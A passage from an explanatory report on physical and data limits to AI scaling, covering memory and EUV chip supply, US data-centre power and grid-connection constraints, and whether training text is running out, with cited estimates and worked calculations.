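The memory makers were the most pessimistic. In statements that CNAS collected in spring 2026, Micron's chief executive said supply would remain well below demand for the foreseeable future, and SK Hynix's chief executive said the shortage could last until 2030. Epoch AI reported in May that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron had effectively sold out of HBM, and that some customers had offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even its EUV machines. Manufacturers can benefit from high prices, so their executives may have a reason to warn of a long shortage. But the customers' offers suggest that they also expect the shortage to last.

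### What AI memory means for phones and PCs

HBM takes up about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and with HBM4 the ratio rises to nearly four. A B300 chip with 288 gigabytes of HBM therefore uses as much wafer area as

$$288 \times 3 = 864\ \text{gigabytes}$$

of ordinary memory. That would be enough for 72 phones with 12 gigabytes each. A rack of 72 such chips uses the memory capacity of about 5,200 phones.

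AI servers also use ordinary DRAM. Each CPU in a Rubin rack has 1,536 gigabytes of it, three times as much as in the previous generation and as much as 128 phones.

AI chips would be much slower if they used ordinary memory instead of HBM, because the edge of a processor has room for only a limited number of connections. By Patel's figures, one stack of HBM4 delivers about 2.5 terabytes per second through roughly 13 millimetres of that edge. Ordinary memory delivers 64 to 128 gigabytes per second through the same width, so HBM is 20 to 40 times faster. With ordinary memory, much of the processor would sit idle while a model generated its answer.

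Some DRAM prices rose by more than 600% in 2025, according to CNAS. Patel estimates that the 12 gigabytes of DRAM in an iPhone used to cost Apple about $50 and now cost about $150, and that storage adds roughly another $50 to the increase. Apple can absorb some of the increase or pass it on to people who are willing to pay $1,000 for a phone. Makers of cheap phones have smaller margins, and memory makes up a larger share of their costs. Patel says Xiaomi and Oppo have cut production of their low-end and mid-range models by half.

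Forecasts of the overall effect vary widely. CNAS cites industry analysts who expected the PC market to shrink by 11% in 2026 and the phone market by 13%. Patel suggested that annual phone sales might fall 27%, from 1.1 billion to 800 million, but his firm's written forecast for consumer devices was a decline of 10% to 15%.

How much would falling sales help AI companies? Chiam and colleagues estimate how much DRAM different declines would free up. They note that a 25% fall in consumer shipments would release nearly 80% as many bits as this year's entire demand for HBM. That makes the gain look larger than it is, because the same wafers would produce only about a third as many bits of HBM. Correcting for this gives the last column below:

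| Fall in consumer shipments | DRAM freed, as a share of total 2026 demand | HBM the same wafers could make, as a share of 2026 HBM demand |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | about 11% |
| 25% | 7% | about 26% |
| 50% | 14% | about 53% |

With HBM4, the gains would be closer to 8%, 20% and 40%. Manufacturers would also need enough equipment to stack the extra memory. Chiam and colleagues think manufacturers had already planned for a 10% to 15% fall in consumer sales, so a decline of that size might not free up anything new.

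Making fewer phones would also free up processor wafers. If a quarter of the N3 wafers intended for phones in 2026 went to AI instead, TSMC could make about 700,000 more Rubin chips, as long as it could get the memory for them. Patel's figures suggest this would be roughly two gigawatts' worth of chips. But phones that use N3 are mostly expensive models, and if Patel is right, those are the ones people will keep buying.

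### How many EUV machines does a gigawatt need?

Patel expects EUV machines to become the main limit on AI chips by 2028 or 2029. He estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin systems needs about 55,000 wafers on the 3-nanometre process, 6,000 on the 5-nanometre process and 170,000 for memory. At 20 EUV passes each, the 3-nanometre wafers need 1.1 million passes. He puts the total for all the wafers at about 2 million passes, which leaves an average of about five for each of the other wafers.

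A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs about 90% of the time. The number of machines needed to make a gigawatt's worth of chips in a year is therefore

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{75 \times 0.9 \times 8{,}760} \approx 3.4.$$

Patel rounds this to three and a half machines, which cost about $1.2 billion. The data centre that uses the chips costs about $50 billion.

The machines keep working for many years, so the total number in use matters more than one year's sales. Patel estimates that chipmakers already have 250 to 300. If they used all of them for AI, they could make chips for roughly 70 to 85 gigawatts a year. That is far more than the roughly 20 gigawatts he expects the United States to add in 2026, although phones, PCs and other products need many of the same machines. Patel says the main problem in 2026 and 2027 is a lack of cleanrooms to put machines in.

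He assumes that ASML will make about 70 machines in 2026, 80 in 2027 and just over 100 a year by 2030. That would bring the total to around 700, enough to make chips for 200 gigawatts a year if all of them were used for AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take 182 machines, about a quarter of the total. OpenAI could reach that goal, but Anthropic, Google and others could not all do the same and still leave enough machines for other uses.

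In July 2026, ASML said it could make about 65 standard EUV machines that year and planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027, to about 85. It was also considering another 30% increase in 2028, to between 104 and 110, which would take it past 100 machines a year about two years earlier than Patel expected. By October, it was considering an even larger increase.

A faster expansion in 2028 would add only a few dozen machines to the several hundred that chipmakers would have by 2030 anyway. If ASML made 107 machines a year from 2028 to 2030, chipmakers would have 720 to 770 by the end of the decade, enough for roughly 210 gigawatts a year instead of 200.

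The figure of three and a half machines per gigawatt will also change. ASML keeps increasing how many wafers its machines can process per hour, which Patel leaves out for simplicity. But a later version of Rubin will carry about four times as much memory per chip, so a gigawatt will need more memory wafers unless the chip's power use rises in proportion. Patel's calculation is useful for judging whether a plan is roughly feasible, but it can't give a precise ceiling for 2030.

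### Are chips the binding constraint?

CNAS argued in May 2026 that chip production had become the binding constraint on AI computing, replacing the shortage of data-centre power that had been the most common limit in 2024 and 2025. It expected the chip shortage to last through at least the end of 2026.

CNAS's best evidence of a shortage is that companies tried to order more chips and couldn't get them. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity, and Google reportedly couldn't meet its production targets for 2026. CNAS also says that customers had booked all the output of TSMC's planned fourth factory in Arizona before construction began.

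The other evidence is weaker. CNAS points out that renting an H100 cost more in 2026 than it had several years earlier, even though newer chips are much better. This suggests that computing capacity is scarce, but a shortage of powered data centres could also raise rents. The many executives CNAS quotes don't all agree. Wei said the bottleneck was wafers, not power. In late 2025, Microsoft was still more worried about energy, and Altman said the problem "goes back and forth" between chips and other inputs.

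Some of this disagreement probably comes from differences between companies. One that signed power contracts early may be short of chips, while another may have chips on order but not enough power to run them. The shortages also affect each other, because a company that expects to be short of power orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to build factories.

CNAS has a policy interest too. It wants tighter limits on chip exports to China, and its case is stronger if every exported chip means one fewer for American companies. It also relies on SemiAnalysis for several charts, so the two sources aren't fully independent. Still, the October statements from TSMC and ASML support its view that chip supply is tight, and suggest that the shortage will last longer than CNAS expected. They don't settle whether chips are the tightest limit everywhere, especially if, as some now claim,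 there are more finished chips than powered sites ready to use them.

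## Is there enough electricity?

The United States can probably generate enough electricity for AI in the long run, but it can't deliver that electricity to every new data centre as soon as AI companies want it. New sites wait for grid connections, power plants, transformers and permits. Many developers are now building their own gas-fired plants instead of waiting. Analysts disagree about how much computing capacity these problems will delay.

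### How much power AI needs

Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full power would take about 30 gigawatts, close to New York State's peak demand of about 31 gigawatts. Epoch AI multiplied each chip's rated power by the number sold, and then by 2.5 to cover everything else in a data centre. The total therefore includes any chips still in warehouses, and actual consumption is lower because chips don't all run at full power at once.

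Figures for 2026 are rougher. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) put AI's demand in July at "tens of gigawatts" and found that data centres' power needs had roughly doubled every year. Another doubling would bring the total to about 60 gigawatts by the end of 2026. That seems plausible, since *US Grid Constraints*, a SemiAnalysis article (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), forecasts that the United States alone will add 21 gigawatts of data centres that year. Larger figures usually cover more than AI. For example, the 136 gigawatts given for the end of 2026 in EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Forecasts 316 GW of Worldwide Data Center IT Capacity* (2026) covers data centres of every kind.

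Processors account for only about 40% of an AI data centre's power at peak. If they draw 100 megawatts, the other parts of the servers bring the total to 153 megawatts, by Epoch AI's ratios. Network switches and other computing equipment bring it to 174, and cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment bring it to 244. Most of these ratios come from Nvidia's designs for its GB200 systems, and real sites vary, particularly in how efficiently they cool their chips.

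Announcements often mix these measures. Plans for Project Jupiter, a site in New Mexico that Oracle is developing for OpenAI, include 1.3 gigawatts of computing equipment and a 2.45-gigawatt power plant. Cooling and losses would raise the site's demand to about 1.8 gigawatts. The rest of the plant's capacity is presumably a reserve in case some generators fail.

The largest training runs matter especially to power companies because they have needed so much electricity in one place. In August 2025 they drew 100 to 150 megawatts each, according to EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the electricity industry's research institute wrote with Epoch AI. To forecast growth, the paper divides the growth in training compute by the two things that hold power demand down, which are more efficient hardware and longer training runs. With values from the middle of its ranges, the calculation is

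$$\frac{4.2}{1.4 \times 1.15} \approx 2.6.$$

Power demand would then grow 2.6-fold a year. The paper's own range is 2.2 to 2.9, and Epoch AI concludes that the largest runs will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030. This is a forecast of how much power developers would want if trends continued, and it doesn't model whether anyone could supply it. The largest US power plant can produce about 7 gigawatts, so a run drawing 10 gigawatts or more would probably need several plants or have to be spread over several sites.

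Construction so far is consistent with the lower part of the forecast. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year.

### Too few power plants

"Power shortage" can mean too few power plants, too little grid capacity, delayed equipment or a missing permit. For example, a new power plant doesn't help a data centre that is still waiting for a transformer.

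S&P Global's *Data center loads drive gas turbine orders to highest level since 2000* (2026) reports that the United States has more than 90 gigawatts of power capacity under construction, most of it solar, wind and batteries. But grid operators count only the part they can rely on when supplies are tightest. Solar farms all produce at about the same time of day and stop after sunset, so each new one adds less dependable capacity. Four-hour batteries can cover short gaps in supply, but once a grid has enough of them, the remaining risk is longer gaps. After these adjustments, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the country to add only about 15 gigawatts of dependable capacity a year, rising to 20 or more by the end of the decade. They expect less than 10 gigawatts of new gas plants a year in 2026 and 2027.

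They also estimate that spare capacity, after allowing for peak demand and required reserves, will fall below zero by 2027. PJM, which runs the grid from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina, is already short. Its auction for 2027–28 secured about 134 gigawatts, about 6.5 gigawatts less than it needed to meet its target reserve margin of 20%. The actual margin was 14.4%.

The shortage is mainly at peak times, and many plants have capacity to spare during the rest of the year. In the scenario with higher data-centre demand in Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026), existing gas and coal plants run more until 2030 because little new generation arrives in time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the grid could support another 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25% by partly shutting down at peak times. That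 is equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours a year. Operators have been slow to do this, partly because of technical difficulties and partly because idle chips are so expensive that companies will pay very high prices for power to keep them running.

### How a site gets connected

A new power plant or data centre needs the grid operator's permission to connect. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) describes the process, which is similar on every major US grid. The developer joins a queue, usually first come, first served. The operator then simulates the grid at peak demand with the new site attached, finds any equipment that would overload, and estimates the cost of upgrading it. If the developer accepts the cost, the operator works out how to physically connect the site and gives a second quote. They then sign an agreement, and the local utility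 starts the upgrades.

For grid connection agreements signed in 2023, the median wait from request to signature was 34 months, and construction comes after that. The median power plant that connected in 2023 had waited 55 months, compared with less than 20 in 2005.

Developers slow the queue by asking for more connections than they need. Some apply at several locations to see which is cheapest, and others apply before they have a customer. Since 2000, developers have withdrawn 72% of requests. When a project drops out, the operator may have to repeat the studies for projects behind it, because it had assumed that the withdrawn project's upgrades would be built. After one wind farm had started operating, a repeat study raised its bill for upgrades from $33.5 million to $99 million. Many operators now study projects in groups so that one withdrawal matters less, but the backlog has kept growing.

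In PJM, getting through the queue is no longer the hardest part of building a power project. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that about 57 gigawatts of projects have finished their studies and have either signed agreements or been offered them. But since 2020, developers have abandoned about 24 gigawatts of projects that had signed agreements, largely because of permit problems, late equipment and failed financing.

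Texas connects power plants faster because its grid operator, ERCOT, lets a new plant start before grid upgrades are ready if it agrees to cut its output when the lines are full. But in April 2026 ERCOT had a backlog of more than 410 gigawatts of requests from large electricity users, nearly five times the state's record demand, according to Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. They consider 311 gigawatts of this to be data centres that are unlikely to be built. Texas now requires applicants to show that they control the site and to pay at least $100,000 for a study, and these rules have begun to reduce speculative requests.

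A place in the queue doesn't guarantee a date. A utility might promise a data centre 500 megawatts in 2027 and later delay it to 2029 because it can't get the transformers or circuit breakers. The utility often pays no penalty. In June 2026 federal regulators told six grid operators to justify their rules for connecting large users or propose new ones, with answers due in November.

### Turbines and transformers

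Orders for gas turbines reached 51 gigawatts in 2025, the most since the record of 66 gigawatts in 2000. S&P Global counted another 18 gigawatts in the first quarter of 2026, a pace of 72 gigawatts a year. Some buyers have no site for their turbines and hope to resell them, so orders overstate how many plants developers will build.

Turbines and the transformers that connect them to the grid now take three to four years to arrive, about twice as long as before. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric are booked three to four years ahead for their main equipment. Shortages of small parts can also cause delays. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that suppliers quote three to five years for certain insulated connectors, and manufacturers can't deliver a large transformer without them. New factories will help, but one that Hitachi Energy announced in September 2025 won't open until 2028.

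Buyers can pay to move up the queue for turbines. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes a developer selling its delivery slot for 16% more than the turbine's original price, or 46% more with all costs included. Such a sale gets the buyer a turbine years earlier but doesn't increase the total supply.

### Permits and local opposition

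By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had proposed temporary bans on new data centres. These proposals have stopped very little so far. Maine came closest to enacting a statewide ban, but its governor vetoed it, and developers had planned less than 5 megawatts of data-centre capacity there. Knuhtsen and colleagues find that opposition rarely stops a well-funded project but can delay it by months or longer.

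Higher electricity bills are one reason for the opposition. Wholesale prices on PJM's grid rose 76% in the year to early 2026, and the grid's independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of that rise to data centres. Some analysts blame PJM's forecasts instead. The national evidence is mixed. Ostrovsky notes that prices in several states with many data centres rose less than average between 2020 and 2025.

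### Building a private power plant

Developers who can't wait for a grid connection can generate electricity on site, which is called behind-the-meter power because the plant sits on the customer's side of the electricity meter. When xAI opened its first Memphis data centre in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so it installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. Many such plants are temporary and become backup once the site connects to the grid, but Meta has designed a campus in Ohio that will never connect to PJM's grid.

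Holbrook and colleagues describe the main options:

| Equipment | Typical unit | Attraction | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbines based on jet engines | 30–115 megawatts | Reach full power in 5 to 8 minutes | Long waits; air pollution |
| Large gas turbines | About 400 megawatts | Very efficient when combined with steam turbines | Slow to build; first free slots after 2030 |
| Piston engines | 0.5–20 megawatts | Less competition from utilities | Need the same electricians as the data centre |
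| Fuel cells | Many small units | Little air pollution; easier permits | Costly extra equipment; unproven at gigawatt scale |
| Solar panels and batteries | Varies | No fuel or air permit | Need a lot of land and storage |

A power plant for a gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $5 billion to build, roughly a tenth of the cost of the data centre. Holbrook and colleagues argue that a gigawatt of computing equipment can earn $100 billion a year, which would pay for the plant in about 20 days. The revenue estimate assumes the site sells all its output at the price outside developers pay, whereas OpenAI uses about half its compute for research. But even at a tenth of that revenue, opening a year earlier would bring in $10 billion, twice the cost of the plant.

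Reliable power is harder to get. The US grid is available about 99.93% of the time, so the average customer is without power for about six hours a year. A private plant needs spare generators to match that. AI companies have responded partly by accepting more interruptions. Many of Meta's own AI data centres aim for only 99% availability, which allows about 88 hours a year without power.

AI training also puts unusual strain on generators, because thousands of chips start and stop working at the same time. At xAI's first Memphis site, demand jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second. These swings can wear out turbine shafts, so xAI added 150 megawatts of Tesla batteries to smooth demand. A site that relies on fuel cells or batteries also needs extra protection against short circuits, because they can't produce the large surge of current that normally trips a circuit breaker.

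Gas turbines and engines also emit nitrogen oxides, which can worsen respiratory disease. In a 2025 analysis for *TIME*, researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide rose sharply in neighbourhoods near xAI's Memphis turbines after xAI installed them. In most areas, a plant of this kind that could emit more than 250 US tons of any one regulated pollutant a year needs a full federal review. Even with good controls, emitting 0.1 grams per kilowatt-hour, a 250-megawatt plant running all year would produce

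$$250{,}000 \times 8{,}760 \times 0.1 \approx 219\ \text{million grams},$$

or about 241 US tons. A gigawatt-scale plant would emit several times the limit.

Project Jupiter's developer tried to avoid the full review by dividing the site's turbines into two plants. One could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, but the developer promised to cap it at 248.9. State officials objected that they couldn't enforce a cap so close to the limit. The developer lowered both plants' caps to 245 tons, but after about 7,000 public comments and plans for a hearing, it replaced the turbines with fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. In August 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court paused the new permit too. The project also needs a gas pipeline, which still had no approved route when it missed its contractual start date that month.

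Developers have finished few of these private plants. In June, Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* used permits and satellite images to identify four sites with a combined 2 gigawatts. Cleanview expected 3 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and 5 to 13 by the end of 2027, depending on delays. Holbrook and colleagues also expect about 3 gigawatts in 2026, but they count 75 gigawatts of firm equipment orders.

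### Can companies pay their way around delays?

Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. The main reason, according to Ostrovsky, is that electricity costs little compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can also afford expensive power. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. High prices have also attracted new suppliers. Holbrook and colleagues counted 12 manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centres in 2025 and 22 a year later. One of them, the engine maker INNIO, plans to raise its output from 3.5 gigawatts a year to about 10 by 2030.

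Morgan Stanley is more pessimistic. According to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Projects 32-Gigawatt U.S. Data Center Power Gap by 2028* (2026), the bank expects US data center developers to be 32 gigawatts short of power by 2028, or 34% of what they need, and 72 gigawatts short by 2029. Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, quotes its analysts as saying there are "more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them."

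The bank's estimate already includes a lot of private generation. For 2026 to 2028, it forecasts 19 gigawatts from on-site turbines and engines and 6 gigawatts from fuel cells, according to 李 in *ASIC、存储和光模块等组件的“尾部风险*.

Morgan Stanley and SemiAnalysis seem to expect similar demand. Morgan Stanley's shortfall of 32 gigawatts is 34% of the total need, which implies a need of about 94 gigawatts over the three years. SemiAnalysis expects annual US additions to grow from 21 gigawatts in 2026 to 84 in 2030. Growth at a constant percentage rate would bring total additions to about 93 gigawatts by the end of 2028. The two disagree mainly about how much private generation will be ready in time.

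If private plants alone had to close the gap, developers would need about 57 gigawatts of them by the end of 2028, the 25 that Morgan Stanley expects plus the missing 32. SemiAnalysis's 75 gigawatts of orders would be enough if they were all filled in time. But Cleanview's best case is only 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027, leaving 44 to finish in 2028. 李 cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that the existing workforce can support only 10 to 20 gigawatts of new gas generation a year. Some shortfall looks likely, even though engines and fuel cells may need fewer specialists and Cleanview counted only projects with signed tenants as of June.

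Epoch AI's argument is therefore stronger for one company than for the whole industry. A rich company can outbid others for turbines and electricians, but companies can't all do so at once. A consultant to PJM made a similar point in S&P Global's *Gas turbine, copper supply seen as near-term data center constraints in PJM* (2026), calling the shortage "not simply a price equation" because higher bids don't quickly produce more turbines. Recent projects took about 36 months from ordering a turbine to starting it, so most plants ordered now wouldn't open before 2029.

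If power falls short by a third, buyers can delay orders, replace older chips at sites that already have power, or build abroad, rather than leave a third of new chips in warehouses. Morgan Stanley has lowered its forecast of the US share of the world's computing from 60% to 55%. Amazon usually buys servers only a few months before a data centre opens. If shortages of memory and wafers keep chip sales below the bank's forecast, developers will need less power and the shortfall will be smaller.

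### Are half of 2026's projects late?

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported figures from the research firm Sightline Climate, which expected about 12 gigawatts of US data centres to open that year but found only about 5 gigawatts under construction. Other outlets turned this into a claim that half of the year's capacity faced delay or cancellation. In October, Bryant reported that another firm, Currence, had similarly found that construction had not started on half of the large projects announced for 2026.

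Knuhtsen and colleagues checked projects individually, using local filings and satellite images. They say the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. Many of the missing projects were never realistic. One developer announced a 5-gigawatt campus, with 300 megawatts due in 2026, but its website had little beyond a contact button, and satellite images showed no work on the land. Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast for the end of 2026 by about 1% for data centres that the big cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5% for those they rent.

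Some projects run late. A New Jersey developer building for the cloud company Nebius promised 100 megawatts by the end of 2025 and had delivered about 25 by mid-December. Suppliers sent some equipment late, and installing the cooling and electrical systems took much longer than putting up the building. The full 50-megawatt first phase still took less than a year, which is fast for the industry.

SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts and has an interest in discrediting rival ones. A steady forecast doesn't prove that the buildings will open on time, and the company's estimates for individual sites can change a lot. In June it expected Project Jupiter to get its first power in 2029, but by September it expected the first gas in April or May 2027. Its main point still holds. The claim that half the projects are late may be roughly true of announcements, but it greatly overstates how much serious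 construction is behind schedule.

The most recent evidence suggests delay more than cancellation. According to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026), the bank estimated in November that about 5 gigawatts of US capacity planned for 2028 might open in 2029 instead, while the large cloud companies broadly kept their spending plans. That is about 5% of the 94 gigawatts implied by the bank's October estimate. The November estimate covers when data centres will open, not whether they will have enough electricity, so it doesn't replace the 32-gigawatt gap. Oracle's 1.3-gigawatt site in Wisconsin could face both a delay and a shortage of electricity. Regulators have restarted the approval process for its transmission line, and the site may not get full power until October 2028 or even spring 2029, when its servers could already be installed.

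## Is training data running out?

A reasoning model needs text for pre-training and tasks with a reliable grader for reinforcement learning. Developers don't seem to have run out of human-written text, and they can get more use out of it by repeating and rewriting it, up to a point. Good tasks are harder to get outside mathematics and programming, because someone has to find a reliable way to grade the answers.

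### How much text is there?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, tried to work out when AI developers would use up the public text on the web. Their updated estimate, from 2024, starts with the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. The average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, which gives

$$250\ \text{billion} \times \frac{7{,}000}{4} \approx 440\ \text{trillion tokens}.$$

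Nobody outside Google knows the size of the index, so the paper gives a wide range of 130 to 2,100 trillion tokens, with a median of 510 trillion.

Much of this text is low quality. After removing duplicates, developers can use perhaps 10% to 40% of it without making the model noticeably worse. But they can train on the good text more than once, which the paper estimates is worth three to five times as much as a single pass. With values from the middle of both ranges, the effective stock is 510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.9, or about 400 trillion tokens.

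The largest datasets at the time had roughly 10 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the largest would reach 400 trillion tokens in a little over four years. The paper's full model gave a median date of 2028 and a range of 2026 to 2032.

Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to find other sources of data when public human-written text runs out, so they didn't predict that AI progress would stop then. Some obvious sources wouldn't help much. Using private messages and closed social networks might put off the date by a year and a half, but it would seriously harm people's privacy. Paying ten million people to type eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, but it would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

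### Has the forecast come true?

Judging by published figures, training data is not running out yet. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2024. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the largest V4 model used 33 trillion, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 45 trillion, including some images, for the model released in September. The total grew about 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, DeepSeek would reach 400 trillion tokens in early 2030, later than the median forecast but within the range. The leading American companies rarely publish the size of their datasets, which may be larger.

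Demand for text has probably grown more slowly because developers found other uses for their compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large pre-trained model, disappointed many people in early 2025. GPT-5 then broke the pattern of each GPT model being about a hundred times larger than the last. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote that AI companies were concentrating on reinforcement learning instead.

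The web is also getting worse as a source of training data. Jassem (2026) reports in *Creeping AI* that about one in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation. DeepSeek filters out poor machine translations and text from weaker models, which it regards as "implicit duplication" because they mostly restate what is already in the dataset. Counting new pages therefore overstates how fast the supply of useful training text is growing.

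Some AI companies are buying old books to use as training data. *AI companies are buying up old books* (Toohey, 2026) describes orders of 1,000 to a million books printed before 2022, when AI-written text was still rare. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a US federal judge ruled that Anthropic could buy printed books, scan them and train on them without the authors' permission, but he did not excuse the pirated copies it had kept. Even a million different books of 100,000 words each would add only about 130 billion tokens, or 0.3% of DeepSeek's latest dataset, so buyers must want them for their quality.

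Data shortages are worse in some languages and subjects. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. Models can learn mathematics from English text, so the shortage of Chinese text probably limits their knowledge of Chinese law, history and culture more than their reasoning.

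### Reading the same text again

The simplest way to stretch a limited stock is to train on it several times. In experiments that first appeared in 2023, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025) found that up to four passes worked almost as well as the same amount of fresh text. Later passes added less and less. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, set out the formula behind this result:

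$$\hat{D} = U\left(1 + R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)\right)$$

Here $U$ is the number of unique tokens, $R$ is the number of extra passes after the first, and $R^{*}$ controls how quickly repeats lose their value. $\hat{D}$ is the number of fresh tokens that would work equally well. If $R^{*}$ is 15, four passes are equivalent to $3.7U$ fresh tokens and 16 passes to $10.5U$. More passes can never bring the equivalent above $16U$.

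According to this formula, extra passes may be useless but never do harm. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of small models and found that they do. A model that sees the same text too often begins to memorise it, and its predictions on new text get worse. Larger models reach this point sooner. The simplest version of their own formula treats repeated tokens as if they were fresh but adds a penalty,

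$$P \times R \times \frac{N}{U},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $P$ is a constant that they fit to the results.

They then used three formulas to plan training runs with 500 million unique tokens. Each formula gives the model size and number of passes over the data for a given amount of compute. The oldest, known as Chinchilla, treats repeated tokens as new. The scores below are perplexities, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

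| Formula | Plan for 1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | Score | Plan for 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 390 million parameters, 8 passes | 18.95 | 700 million parameters, 10 passes | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 550 million, 6 passes | 18.65 | 950 million, 7 passes | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 700 million, 5 passes | 18.48 | 2.2 billion, 3 passes | 17.73 |

With the first two formulas, doubling the compute made the model worse. The extra compute helped only when it went into a larger model trained on the text for fewer passes.

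Changes to the training method can delay the damage from repeating text. One such change is stronger weight decay, which makes memorising harder by pulling the model's parameters towards zero. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found that their most oversized models needed 30 times the usual weight decay. They also averaged the predictions of several separately trained models, and estimate that the two methods together could match ordinary training with 5.17 times less text. In a separate test on mathematical text, a group of models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens beat ordinary training on 73 billion.

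The 5.17 figure assumes unlimited compute and comes from experiments with 200 million tokens. DeepSeek's latest dataset is 225,000 times larger. The researchers expect the gain to persist with more text, but nobody has published a test near full scale. Further techniques also seem to add less once weight decay is well tuned. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that hiding random tokens from the model during part of its training helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

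*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that the best number of training passes over high-quality data differs a lot by subject, so developers can't use the same number of passes for a whole dataset.

### Can models write their own training text?

Text that a model has written for training is called synthetic data. When the work is checkable, developers usually produce it in three steps, as in *OriGent* (2026), which trains agents for hardware engineering:

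1. **Generate.** DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash attempted 8,861 tasks.
2. **Filter.** It produced 8,607 attempts that passed the tasks' checks. A further quality filter left 8,447 tasks.
3. **Retrain.** The developers trained their own model to imitate the attempts that were left, which gave it about 256 million tokens to learn from.

Filtering a model's output adds information, because the output alone contains only what the model has already learned, along with its mistakes. For example, running a program shows whether it works, which is information the model may not have had when it wrote the program.

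Real documents can also supply the information in synthetic training text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), a model rewrote each of 164,000 web documents up to 32 times in the style of an encyclopedia. Training on the originals and the rewrites worked as well as training on 1.48 times as much real text, but the benefit had levelled off by 32 versions. Inserting explanations that connected each part of a document to the next raised the figure to 1.80 times. The model that did the rewriting had learned from far more text than the model being trained, so some of the gain may come from what it already knew. The researchers argue that this doesn't explain all of the gain.

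Rewriting could also rescue some of the text that developers now throw away. *From Data to Device* (2026) took 84 billion tokens of mediocre German web text and had a model rewrite it as textbooks and blog posts. Models trained only on the rewritten text did about as well as models trained on better original text. If this works generally, the usable share of the web may be higher than 10% to 40%.

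### When does self-training degrade a model?

Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a rare fact, and a model learns from these documents perfectly and writes 1,000 new ones. The chance that none of the new documents mentions the fact is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If that happens and the next model learns only from the new documents, the fact may be lost permanently. Researchers call this kind of decline over several generations of models "model collapse".

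Whether models degrade when trained on model output depends largely on whether the original data is kept. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) analyses a simple statistical model that learns repeatedly from its own output. If each generation's data replaces the last, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total after ten rounds is ten times the error from the first. If the new data is added to the old instead, round $k$ adds only $1/k^2$ as much error as the first. The total is then about 1.5 times the first round's error after ten rounds and never exceeds 1.65 times. The paper reports that experiments broadly agree with the theory.

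*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves, for a simple kind of data, that fully replacing real data with synthetic data leads to collapse, and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Position* (2025), a paper about what "model collapse" means, quotes a more pessimistic claim that collapse persists unless synthetic data becomes a vanishing share of the total. The dispute is partly about how to define collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* counts only error that grows without limit, so a model could become somewhat worse without meeting that definition.

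The proofs also leave out checking, which developers rely on. R1-Zero got much better at mathematics by learning from its own attempts because a program had graded them. No program can check the content of ordinary text, so developers keep their human-written data and try to filter the rest. DeepSeek removed mass-produced pages from V4's dataset for this reason. Full replacement therefore poorly describes how companies train models in 2026, although unlabelled AI text on the web could still slowly lower the quality of the data they collect.

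### Building tasks for reinforcement learning

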